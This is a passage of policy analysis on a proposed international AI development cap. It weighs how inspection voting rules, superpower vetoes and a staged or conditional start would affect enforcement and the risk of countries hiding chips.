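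Wider voting rights would help most with inspections. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each block an inspection of themselves or their allies. If a council of nine decided instead, with no vote for the accused and five of the other eight votes needed to order an inspection, neither superpower could block one on its own. Both might refuse to join for that reason, and no cap can work without them. They might accept a narrower change in which the larger council could order inspections and publish the results, while they kept their veto over new rules. Publishing the results would not stop a superpower from cheating, but it would make it harder for other countries to claim they did not know.

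The order in which countries take on obligations matters too. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then moving in stages to the full agreement, so that governments can test each other before they give anything up. The conditional start that Leahy and Alfour want would spare any country from having to stop first, but it would not protect members from a government that hid its chips before signing.
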